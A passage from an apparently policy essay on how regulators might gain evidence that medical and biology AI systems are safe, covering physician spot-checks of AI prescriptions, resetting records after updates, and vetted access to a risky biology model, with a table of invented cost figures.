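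The thresholds provide only moderate evidence. If physicians find no harmful prescription among the first 100, the true rate could still be 3%. If they find none among 500, it could still be 0.6%. The weekly sample also finds rare errors slowly. If a physician checked 20 prescriptions a week and one in 500 was wrong, a wrong one would turn up about every six months. That delay is tolerable for acne creams, because a bad choice usually causes irritation, which the patient notices and can end by stopping the cream. It would be too long for a drug that damages the liver without symptoms.

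The record could also make the system look better than it is, because a physician who has approved 80 sensible prescriptions in a row may stop reading them carefully. Authorities could test for this by inserting a few deliberately wrong prescriptions. An update can invalidate the record too. If the developer replaces the model after the 500th patient, the earlier results come from a system that no longer exists, so the count should start again, at least for the functions that changed. A developer that has few patients and updates twice a year would then need a physician to check every result indefinitely.

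Utah's pilot is too recent to have produced useful results. It also tests a common condition, with plenty of patients and many physicians who can tell whether a prescription is correct. In a rare disease, the reviewing doctor may be no better than the AI, and the few doctors who are better may not have time to review its prescriptions.

### Vetted access and danger to outsiders

None of these lighter forms of proof suits an AI system that could help someone cause an epidemic, because having few users or no recorded incidents does not show that it is safe. A government can instead pay for the safety tests of a biology model with 200 users and still require the model to pass them.

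Another option is to restrict who can use the model. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI announced a scheme to give approved life sciences organisations a less restricted version of the model, which would still refuse to help make weapons. The company said it would consider each applicant's plans, security and biosafety controls.

The earlier example of a specialised biology model can show when vetting users is better than withdrawing the model. Withdrawal halved the danger of an outbreak but caused two more patient deaths a year. Suppose vetting achieves 90% of that reduction and shuts out a tenth of the legitimate researchers, causing 0.2 more deaths a year.

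| Yearly chance of an outbreak | Net change in deaths with vetted access | Net change in deaths with withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | +0.155 | +1.95 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −4.3 | −3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −44.8 | −48 |

On these invented figures, open access is best if the chance is below 1 in 225,000, withdrawal is best if it is above roughly 1 in 2,800, and vetting is best in between. Because that middle range spans a factor of 80, vetting is attractive when nobody can estimate the danger closely. If the chance is below that range, vetting is the wrong choice, but it does much less damage than a mistaken withdrawal.

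The result depends on the 90% figure. Vetting stops strangers, but an approved researcher can misuse the model, and a thief can use a stolen password. Vetting gives no protection if someone copies the model itself. A developer can reduce the first two risks by logging requests and limiting how much one account can do, though researchers may object that the logs reveal unpublished work.

The cost of vetting depends on the number of users or institutions, so the total is low for a small group. If a check costs 500 euros per person, approving the forty researchers who study one snake toxin costs 20,000 euros, and the developer does not have to redesign its filter for them. But the checks favour applicants who are easy to recognise. A large university has a biosafety committee and a legal department that can answer a questionnaire in a week. A two-person company working on a rare disease may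 have neither, and a researcher in a country where the developer has no staff may wait months for an answer. A scheme that accepts references from hospitals, research funders or patient groups could admit more of these applicants, but it would also mean trusting more people to judge who is safe.
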